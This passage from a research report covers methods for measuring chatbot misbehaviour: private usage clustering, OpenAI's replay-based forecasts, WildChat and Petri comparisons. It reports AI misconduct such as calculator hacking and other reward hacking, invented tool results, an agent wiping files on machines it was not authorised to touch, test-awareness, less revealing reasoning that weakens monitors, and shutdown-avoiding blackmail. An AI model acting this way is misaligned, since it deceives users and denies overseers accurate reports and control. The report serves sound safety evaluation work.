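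Even the strongest setting gives a fairly loose guarantee. Its total ε is 5, so the presence of one conversation could make a particular output up to e⁵ (about 148) times as likely. At the weakest setting, where the total is 17, the factor is about 24 million, so the formal guarantee offers very little protection.

The descriptions also became vaguer. When one user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the non-private system put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because "Russian" was not on the keyword list. A language model comparing the two systems' summaries rated Urania's better in 62–70% of cases, but when it scored them separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5. A red team that depended on the keyword list would have a similar problem with a new kind of attack,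 because the attack would not have a name yet.

Annamalai and colleagues also attacked Urania, using much looser privacy settings than a real system should have. With ε at 25, the attacker answered correctly 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio. With ε at 50, the range was 58% to 100%. Differential privacy therefore helped considerably, but how much it helped depended on its settings.

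Google has since used Urania on real data. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. They produced about 800 clusters. The total ε for all their aggregate statistics was at most 0.04, so one conversation can change the probability of any result by only about 4%.

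The researchers could use such strong privacy protection because they were studying common uses. If they used the whole privacy allowance for a single count, the noise would typically be about 35. That is a small error for a cluster of 2,600 conversations, roughly the average in this study, but it is more than half the size of a cluster of 50, the smallest they published. They also kept only the recreational clusters that matched known social media trends, so the study was not designed to find unexpected misuse.

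### Counting rare behaviour privately

Urania loses rare topics mainly because it discovers its categories privately. Counting an already defined behaviour is much easier. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, proposes a system that fixes its list of concepts before processing the private data. Each record contributes at most 1 in total, which can be divided among several concepts. The system adds up the contributions and adds noise to the totals. Because the concepts stay the same, an analyst can compare results from different months, which Urania's changing clusters do not allow.

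Suppose a tester defines "applied pressure after a refusal" as a concept, and it occurs in 25 of 250,000 conversations. If each conversation counts towards only one concept and ε is 1, the noise will change the count by less than 3 about 95% of the time, so the published figure would usually be between 22 and 28. A minimum cluster size of 50 would have hidden the behaviour. Razeghi's system reports only the leading concepts, but the same guarantee would cover publishing every noisy total. He tested it on consumer complaints and on reviews of products and restaurants, so its accuracy on chatbot conversations is unknown. Adding noise also doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes.

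Urania's guarantee also protects individual conversations rather than people. For somebody with 40 conversations in the data, the privacy loss could reach 40 times the stated ε, so an ε of 0.1 could grow to 4. To protect a whole person, Razeghi's system limits how much each user can contribute. If the limit is 5, the system has to add five times as much noise, and an attacker with a hundred chats can add no more than 5 to the total.

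## Deployment Simulation: replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

Usage studies describe how people have treated public models. A developer about to release a new model also wants to know how it would behave under the same treatment. In June 2026 OpenAI announced Deployment Simulation, a method that replays recent ChatGPT conversations with the unreleased model and counts how often it misbehaves. The company can check the resulting forecast after release.

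### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT for hotels in Lisbon, rejects two of its suggestions and asks what five nights at the third would cost. GPT-5.2 answers her. Williams and colleagues could turn this conversation into a test of GPT-5.4 in five steps.

First, the researchers pick user messages at random from recent traffic and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message as the prefix. Sampling by message gives long conversations more weight, as Clio's sampling by response does. Second, they delete GPT-5.2's answer about the price and have GPT-5.4 write its own.

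Third, an automated auditor searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described yet. Fourth, the researchers add any new kinds to their list, finalize the instructions for the models that will grade each behaviour, and record how often each behaviour occurs. If 20 of 200,000 answers contain harassment, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. Fifth, once GPT-5.4 is public, they run the same graders on its real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

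The new model writes only one response per prefix, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. GPT-5.4 might have suggested different hotels. More importantly, some of the pressure in a prefix is a reaction to the old model's mistakes. The ChatGPT user who grew impatient waiting for work the old model had falsely promised would still be impatient in the replay, even if the new model never makes such promises. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates, so this limitation may matter little for average rates. It could matter more for problems that build up over a conversation, such as a user's growing delusion.

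### The conversations and the behaviours

The study uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each are with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All are with the "Thinking" versions of these models, which reason before they answer.

Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts and software that calls the model directly. They also left out OpenAI's own employees, its coding agent Codex, and conversations with file attachments, which their system could not process. People who want to hide misuse may prefer temporary chats, and automating misuse requires direct access to the model, so the sample probably contains less adversarial effort than OpenAI's traffic as a whole.

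The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, help with violent crime and encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool. GPT-5 graded the last response in each conversation. For those nine, it also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering.

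To score a forecast, they mainly use the symmetric multiplicative error:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast).

The error is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. Subtracting one rate from the other would make large mistakes about rare behaviours look trivial. For example, a forecast of 1 per 100,000 when the actual rate is 5 is wrong by only 0.004 percentage points, but the behaviour affects five times as many users as the developer expected. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers estimate each rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of flagged responses and N is the total number of responses.

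According to OpenAI, the median error across all the forecasts was 1.5, and the largest errors were roughly ten times greater.

### Forecasting the direction of change

A developer may first want to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared Deployment Simulation with OpenAI's deliberately difficult Challenging Prompts on this question. When the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

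These percentages come from only 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the difficult prompts got seven. In their online summary, Williams and colleagues attribute the percentages to the GPT-5.4 study, but the percentages combine three releases. Four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right, while the difficult prompts got two.

Extremist content accounts for three of the 13, one for each release. The difficult prompts produced no extremist content from any of the models, so they predicted no change, which counted as wrong each time. The simulation was right all three times, but on very little evidence. For GPT-5.4, it forecast a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, which in a sample of about 200,000 is the difference between one flagged response and two. Excluding extremist content, the simulation was right in nine of the ten remaining cases and the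 difficult prompts in seven.

When the researchers also included small changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16, according to Williams and colleagues. The simulation can also forecast behaviours for which OpenAI has no set of difficult prompts, and it got the direction right for 84% of the large changes across all 20 behaviours. This wider coverage is probably a greater advantage than its lead on disallowed content, because a developer doesn't have to write a new test for every behaviour.

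### Forecasting the rate

Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some behaviours are always far more common than others, so a forecaster who knows that ChatGPT conceals uncertainty much more often than it produces extremist content will get a high correlation without knowing anything about the new model. For the 20 published GPT-5.4 forecasts alone, the correlation is about 0.88. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 gives about 0.87.

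Williams and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat this naive assumption, which means that they publicly committed to it and to a way of testing it in advance. The test failed. These are some of the rates behind it, per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts the model's own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
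| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

For the formal test, the researchers used a different score, the average negative log-likelihood:

loss = −[q · ln p + (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)],

where p is the forecast rate and q the rate they later observed. The loss is smallest when p equals q. It grows quickly when a forecast treats something fairly common as very rare.

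The simulation had the smaller loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly larger. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time. Common behaviours dominate the average loss. The simulation did much better on false reports about tools because it predicted that they would triple, but a slightly larger disadvantage on false statements of fact outweighed that gain. It also did worse on calculator hacking.

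Williams and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which made the naive forecast hard to beat. The simulation was more accurate than the naive forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. But looking only at the 11 favours the simulation, because the naive forecast was worst for the behaviours that changed most. A developer can't single out these behaviours before release, since it doesn't know which rates will change. Over all 20 behaviours, both methods had a median error of about 1.5-fold. The naive forecast's worst error was about fivefold, and the simulation's was 21-fold.

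A second preregistered hypothesis was that the simulation would predict real rates more accurately than estimates based on the difficult prompts. For these estimates, the researchers fitted a line to the test results and real rates of three earlier models. The simulation was more accurate in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The history of this result makes it less convincing. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The simulation won eight of nine categories with the new forecasts (p = 0.006). They later found that they had made the difficult-prompt estimates worse than they should have been, and correcting this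 reduced the simulation's wins to six of nine. Because they had seen the outcomes by then, they say that readers should not treat the corrected result as confirmation of their hypothesis. They also corrected a copying error that had favoured the simulation in the comparison with the naive forecast. Both corrections weakened their case, so it is reassuring that they published them.

### Calculator hacking

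In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. If the woman planning her trip asks for the total price of her hotel, the model might type a multiplication into the browser and present this as looking up the price. OpenAI regards this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to do what earns a good score in training instead of what its developers wanted.

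This misuse of the browser first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study. It is also the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT traffic from this period. When they later simulated GPT-5.1's release, their auditor found it, even though the conversations that supplied the prefixes, which came from an older model, did not contain it. Ordinary requests were enough to trigger it, while a tester writing prompts by hand would first have had to imagine that a model might misuse a browser this way.

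This is one success with a fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about, and they call it limited evidence that the auditor would find others. For GPT-5.4, the auditor found nothing new in real conversations. This fits a third preregistered hypothesis, that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of responses.

Calculator hacking was also the method's worst failure. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. The rate for GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so a safety team relying on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved, but the rate roughly tripled. In a sample of about 200,000, the forecast corresponds to about three flagged responses and the true rate to about 70. That gap is too large to be chance, so something about the simulation must have made the behaviour less common.

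### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently, which changes the prefixes, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the environment in which ChatGPT runs, including its tools. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If the model behaves differently than it did in the originals, the difference must come from the simulated environment or from chance.

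Write r(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 replays conversations from GPT-5.2, r(5.4→5.4) for the rate when it replays its own, and r(5.4) for the rate in real use. Then

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left side compares the forecast with the true rate. On the right, the first factor is the effect of using old prefixes, and the second is the effect of the environment. These effects can cancel out. If the old prefixes halve the rate and the environment doubles it, the forecast will exactly match the true rate despite both errors.

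The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without its effect, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating responses with different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this. It is good news for the method that these errors came from the environment, because a developer can improve its software but can't control what users will do.

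The effect of old prefixes was probably small partly because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not cover a sudden jump in what a model can do. If a new model can run a business, people will make requests that no earlier conversation contains. World events also change use quickly, as when election questions to Claude surged in autumn 2026.

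The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI changing ChatGPT's instructions after release. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

### Does the model notice the replay?

Models that recognise a test may behave better in it than they do with real users. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read a transcript and decided whether it came from real use or a test. Second, another model checked whether GPT-5.2's chain of thought mentioned that someone was testing its alignment. Third, they measured "metagaming", any reasoning about how others will oversee or grade the model.

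| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector thinks it is a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | about 100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

By all three measures, the simulation looked much more like real use than the traditional tests did. But the first measure is not very strict, because the detector relied mostly on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to write a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often doing homework or trying out the model.

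Results also vary widely among the traditional tests. The 26.8% figure comes mostly from one large test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the model mentioned an alignment test 44% of the time. In eight of the 15 tests in that group, it never mentioned one. OpenAI says that many of its own tests already use real traffic and don't have this problem, so the comparison applies more to artificial tests than to Challenging Prompts.

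On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, a reader of the post by Williams and colleagues asked what still makes a model suspect a test during a simulation, and whether this tends to happen in the situations that matter most for safety. Someone replied with the examples of tools that return errors and a file that someone has edited since the model last looked at it. They thought such surprises explain why suspicion was slightly lower in the simulation than in real use.

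If that is right, the lower figure is not an advantage. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. A simulation in which tools fail less often would arouse less suspicion but also put less pressure on the model. The average rates of awareness could be almost identical even if the simulation omitted some of the moments testers most need to see.

### Pretending to be the tools

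Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent changes things outside the conversation, often over hundreds of steps. Recreating everything it could interact with may be impossible, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses.

They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.5. They gave the model that imitated the tools four aids:

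- the original session, so that it could repeat the same results and the same failures
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run some commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

They then showed GPT-5.4 the real and simulated endings of a session, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. Random guessing would give 50%.

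A convincing transcript doesn't guarantee that the model behaves as it would in reality, so the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 and found rates of misbehaviour similar to those in the real sessions. This is stronger evidence, but it covers only coding sessions for which OpenAI could recover the full state of the code. The simulation may also be least reliable when a new model does something its predecessor never tried, because the original session is then less helpful.

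### Failures too rare to appear

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Replaying more conversations can reveal rarer failures, and is easier than writing more tests.

For the rarest failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for this bias. This would not help with failures that only a new ability makes possible if the old conversations never require that ability. They therefore present deployment simulation as an addition to red-teaming and other adversarial tests. Outsiders can run it on public conversations, but these gave less accurate forecasts.

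### Use in later releases

OpenAI has reported simulations in several system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In its card for GPT-5.5 (April 2026), OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and warned of significant biases. It also suspected that removing personal details from the conversations to protect users' privacy had distorted the results by causing its grader to wrongly flag the model for fabricating facts.

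The same card reports a test of how well OpenAI's monitor for coding agents would recognise new kinds of misbehaviour. The monitor rates severity from 0 to 4, and level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. OpenAI removed each known category from the monitor's instructions in turn to see how it would rate behaviour its instructions didn't cover. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half at level 3. Since OpenAI's staff mainly review cases at levels 3 and 4, they could easily have overlooked a serious new problem even after the monitor had flagged it.

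OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5, apart from a 40% rise in sexual content and a fall of roughly 40% in bad responses about mental health. It compared simulations of the two models so that errors common to both would tend to cancel out. It treated a change as real if the p-value was below 0.1, without adjusting for the number of behaviours tested. With 20 behaviours, that threshold could produce about two false positives even if nothing had changed.

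When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations for this card, the median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But it could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation too much. For harassment, it had forecast about 56 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5, but only 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported no significant difference between the two models, so most of the drop probably came from changes in measurement. The fifth step, checking forecasts after release, works only if the developer keeps the old version of its graders and software running.

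For coding agents, OpenAI could compare the simulation's prediction with monitoring of its employees' real sessions. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and the monitoring showed an increase of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it chose three others and wiped files on those without asking.

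The simulation in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had the opposite result. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged Astra at level 3 in 34 tasks (0.063%) and Sol in 73 (0.135%), a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. Milder problems were also less common with Astra, but it searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

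Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a possible test more often, in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. Stated suspicion therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though Astra may have had suspicions that it didn't write down.

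OpenAI gives more weight to its test of realism, in which GPT-5.6 Sol mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time. That result shows only what Sol could detect. Astra, a more capable model, may detect signs that Sol misses.

The forecasts also depend on what the graders can see. OpenAI's monitor judges coding agents partly by their chain of thought, but OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models. Some of the fall in flags could therefore reflect less revealing reasoning instead of better behaviour. This matters less for highly destructive actions, which OpenAI's tests suggest a monitor can usually recognise from the actions alone. It matters more for subtle deception, such as deliberately doing poor work, which can look like an honest mistake to anyone who can't follow the model's reasoning.

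## Public chat logs as a substitute for private ones

Only a developer can replay its own users' private conversations. Outside researchers who want to forecast how often a model will misbehave need a substitute, and the public WildChat dataset is the obvious candidate. OpenAI tested it by replaying WildChat conversations with several of its recent models and comparing their behavior with how they had behaved in ChatGPT.

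### What WildChat contains

For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao and colleagues offered the public free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect the chats anonymously. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they gathered a million conversations, with more than 2.5 million turns. People used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers. Users had agreed to the release of their chats, so they may have avoided sensitive subjects.

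Most of the conversations are short, which leaves little room for pressure that builds up over time. In the sample drawn for OpenAI's test in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), about 67% had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

A larger version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in that period. This activity did not look like ordinary conversation, and the study avoided most of it by using only data from before September 2024.

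### How accurate the forecasts were

Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models each write a new final response to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. GPT-5 graded the responses for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers then compared the rates with ChatGPT rates estimated from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model. By the 3/m rule, a sample of 100,000 reliably reveals only behaviours that occur in at least about 3 per 100,000 responses.

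Williams and colleagues report the same experiment for three of the models. The blog post by Sheahan and Carroll adds two older ones, o3 and GPT-5, so some of its figures differ:

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | the same three, o3 and GPT-5 |
| Accuracy of forecast rates | mean error 2.44-fold | 95% of forecasts within about 11-fold |
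| Ordering models by how often they misbehave | 63.9% of pairs correct | mean rank correlation 0.57 |
| Mean error for misaligned behaviour, grader sees reasoning | 2.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Mean error for misaligned behaviour, grader does not | 3.1-fold | 4.0-fold |

Using recent ChatGPT conversations instead of WildChat gave a mean error of 1.75-fold, so the public data was clearly worse. Yet although it was two to three years old, the public data could often distinguish a behaviour that occurs in one in 500 responses from one that occurs in one in 50,000.

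Individual forecasts were much less reliable than the average suggests. Sheahan and Carroll give the 95% range as 1.04 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 11. If a forecast from WildChat were 20 per 100,000, the real rate could easily be 2 or 200. A regulator could use such a forecast to decide which problems to investigate first, but not to check whether a model stays below a legal limit.

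WildChat was also only moderately good at showing which of OpenAI's models was worst for a given behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models twice for each behaviour, by their rate in ChatGPT and by their rate on WildChat, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. If WildChat swapped the first and third of five models and got the others right, Σd² would be 4 + 4 = 8 and ρ would be 0.6. The average of 0.57 was slightly lower. It was still far better than chance, as was the 63.9% of pairs that Williams and colleagues report, although a coin toss would get half of those pairs right.

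For GPT-5.4, copying the real rates for GPT-5.2 would probably have been more accurate than replaying public chats. Across the 20 behaviours for which Williams and colleagues published rates for both models, copying is off by about 1.8-fold on average (on a logarithmic scale). But outsiders did not have the GPT-5.2 rates when GPT-5.4 came out, and if a company publishes no rates, replaying public chats may be the best forecast available.

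An outsider would probably do somewhat worse than OpenAI did. Sheahan and Carroll generated the responses with the same safety systems that ChatGPT uses, and graded them with instructions that OpenAI had already checked for its system cards. A researcher who calls a model directly may bypass some of those systems and get bad responses that ChatGPT's users would never see.

### Weak results for agent work

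Six of the 19 behaviours seemed to Sheahan and Carroll most connected with agents:

- misrepresenting what work the model has completed
- promising to work in the background
- fabricating facts
- lying about tools
- calculator hacking
- concealing uncertainty

They report that errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the other behaviours. This figure can't be on the same scale as the mean error of 3.6-fold, which covers eight misaligned behaviours, including all six. Since no error can be smaller than 1, an ordinary average of 3.6 over the eight limits the average for the six to

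(8 × 3.6 − 2 × 1) / 6 ≈ 4.5.

Sheahan and Carroll call the larger errors "raw", so they may have left out the smoothing that keeps a near-zero forecast from producing a huge ratio. The figure is therefore stronger evidence that WildChat did worse on these behaviours than it is of the size of the difference.

They also found that the six behaviours had a significantly higher loss on the likelihood score OpenAI uses to compare forecasts. But common behaviours contribute most to this score, and several of the six, such as fabricating facts, are among the most common.

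There is still good reason to expect WildChat to do badly here. Few of its conversations call for a tool, and a model is unlikely to misreport a tool's output when it has no reason to use the tool. Calculator hacking was a partial exception. GPT-5.1 did this about as often on WildChat as in real use, probably because a request involving arithmetic is enough to trigger it.

Even this test provides little evidence about agents that work for hours, because the real rates came from ChatGPT, where most use is conversation. Williams and colleagues say researchers would need to validate public data separately for agent work.

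Larger public collections of agent sessions now exist. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs, and warns that such early adopters may not be typical. *AgentLogs* (2026) contains roughly 360,000 tasks from GitHub's cloud agents. It records public activity without asking developers to opt in, which reduces the bias towards sessions that went well. Both collections come from public software projects, so an outsider could often restore the code an agent was working on. Having such code helped make OpenAI's simulated coding sessions realistic. But only a company with private agent logs can check whether replaying these public sessions predicts real failure rates.

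### Grading without the model's reasoning

Outsiders usually can't see the chain of thought that OpenAI's graders read when they look for misaligned behaviour. Forecasts made without it were somewhat less accurate on average in both the paper and the blog post. The difference in the paper was not statistically significant (p = 0.115), but with so few behaviours, the test could easily have missed a real loss of accuracy.

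Some behaviours also differ greatly from the average. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty. If a user asks when a museum closes, and the model reasons that it isn't sure but answers "6 p.m.", a grader that sees only the answer can't tell that the model was unsure. OpenAI's definition of fabricated facts presents the same difficulty, because it requires the model's reasoning to indicate that the information is untrue. Harassment and sexual content are visible in the response itself, so outsiders lose little by not seeing the reasoning.

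### Agreement with Petri

Companies can't normally replay one another's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare models from different companies. They sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each response contained anything it considered misaligned. They gave it no list of behaviours to look for, because companies differ on what content is acceptable.

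They compared the resulting ranking with scores from Petri, an automated auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. According to Anthropic, a researcher writes a short instruction, such as to test whether a model resists being shut down. An AI auditor then invents a scenario, plays the users and the tools, and adapts to what the model does. A judge model scores the conversation for deception, flattery and other behaviours, and for how concerning it is overall. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

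The Petri scores came from a chart that Anthropic's Jan Leike published in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. His example scenarios include a shopping assistant on the dark web and a model that faces imminent shutdown unless it harms humans. These have little in common with a random WildChat prompt, but for the 11 models in both rankings, the Spearman correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order. Both figures are consistent with one model being two places out of position. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the models' names from their release dates, so a wrong inference could have changed the result slightly.

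This correlation is much higher than the 0.57 for OpenAI's own models, but it comes from an easier comparison, between overall scores for models from several companies, which can differ greatly. The 0.57 comes from ranking five related models on one behaviour at a time, where small differences and chance matter more.

### Two explanations for the agreement

Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may reveal general safety tendencies that also appear in dangerous situations. For example, a model that misleads people about small things might also be more likely to deceive its developers about large ones. If so, easy tests on ordinary chats would provide some evidence about behaviour that is too rare or too dangerous to observe directly.

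Sheahan and Carroll's other explanation, which they call more cautious, is that Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary failures, such as complying too readily, making things up or following instructions badly. The two tests would then agree because they measure much the same thing, and readers could learn little from either ranking about sabotage or resistance to shutdown. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

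Research on whether safety has a single underlying factor gives mixed support to the first explanation. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found that aligned behaviours tend to go together across models. But in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), the average correlation between alignment tests was only 0.107, which was above chance but weak. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and needed three factors to describe the results. How strictly a model refused requests was almost unrelated to how truthful it was. Overall scores agree more than individual tests do because averaging reduces noise, but a correlation of 0.973 is still far higher than these results suggest a general trait alone would produce.

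Evidence about Petri gives some support to the second explanation. Leike reports that "agentic misalignment", which includes blackmail to avoid being replaced, has been essentially zero in Claude models since Sonnet 4.5. It therefore can't explain how those models rank against each other. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds that the size of a score depends on how many scenarios could bring out the behaviour, and that this number is largely arbitrary. A different mix of scenarios could therefore give ordinary failures more or less weight.

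In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that Petri's "concerning" score for GPT-5.5 came largely from drastic actions that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing. A short chat on WildChat could hardly produce such actions. GPT-5.5 was also the most willing of the four models tested to comply with blunt harmful requests, a more ordinary failure that also contributed to its score.

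Ahlqvist and colleagues then made the audits more realistic by having a copy of the tested model criticise the auditor's planned messages and choose the most believable one. GPT-5.5's score fell, while the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rose. In the realistic audits, Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work, and Opus 4.8 more often flattered users or reported work it had not done. These models are newer than those in Leike's chart, but the result shows that a Petri ranking can depend on how artificial the scenarios are. When the models compared a standard audit with a real WildChat conversation, they judged the audit more realistic only 1% to 14% of the time.

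A simpler possible explanation for similar rankings is that newer models do better on almost any safety test. Two tests could then rank models similarly even if they measure different things. Leike reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all became more aligned during 2025.

### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could divide Petri's scenarios and scores into two groups before looking at the results. One would cover high-stakes behaviour, such as sabotage, resisting shutdown and undermining human oversight. The other would cover ordinary failures, such as flattery, false claims and excessive compliance. The researchers would then compare the WildChat ranking with each group.

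WildChat should predict the high-stakes ranking nearly as well as the ordinary one if a general signal explains the agreement, but much less well if ordinary failures explain it. Ruling out the effect of release dates would also require comparing models released at about the same time.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) shows that filtering Petri is practical. It kept 101 of 173 scenarios and eight of 38 scoring dimensions, dropping traits such as how funny a model is. This experiment would need a narrower selection, because one of the eight is the general "concerning" score. It would also need more than 11 models, because with 11 a Spearman correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to be clearly different from zero. The high-stakes scenarios would have to be difficult enough that recent models sometimes fail them, or there would be no ranking to predict.

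### An OpenAI model as the judge

Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may have favoured OpenAI's models because they follow policies similar to its own. When they repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, only five of the 105 pairs of models reversed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias.

The agreement with Leike's chart is better evidence against a large bias, at least for the 11 models in both rankings. If GPT-5.4 had strongly favoured OpenAI's models, those models should have ranked noticeably higher than they did in Leike's chart, which came from Anthropic. The comparison doesn't cover the other four models, and a bias too small to change the order could still distort the rates. Repeating the grading with judges from several companies would be a more direct check, as Anthropic did for Petri 2.0 with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

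## Forecasting rare failures from a small set of test queries

Replaying private or public conversations reveals only failures common enough to occur in the sample. If a test finds none, the 3/m rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit is the same whether the model came close to failing a hundred times or never did. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues published a method that uses these near misses. They measure how likely each test query is to cause a failure, then extrapolate from the riskiest queries to a much larger deployment.

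### Three measures of risk

If a model refuses a query 999 times out of 1,000 and gives a harmful answer once, the query's elicitation probability is about 0.001. A tester who samples only one response will almost certainly record a pass.

Suppose people will send a model n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Jones and colleagues define three measures of the risk:

- Worst-query risk is the largest of these probabilities. It shows how well the most effective query will work.
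- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. It counts only queries that produce the behaviour routinely.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once.

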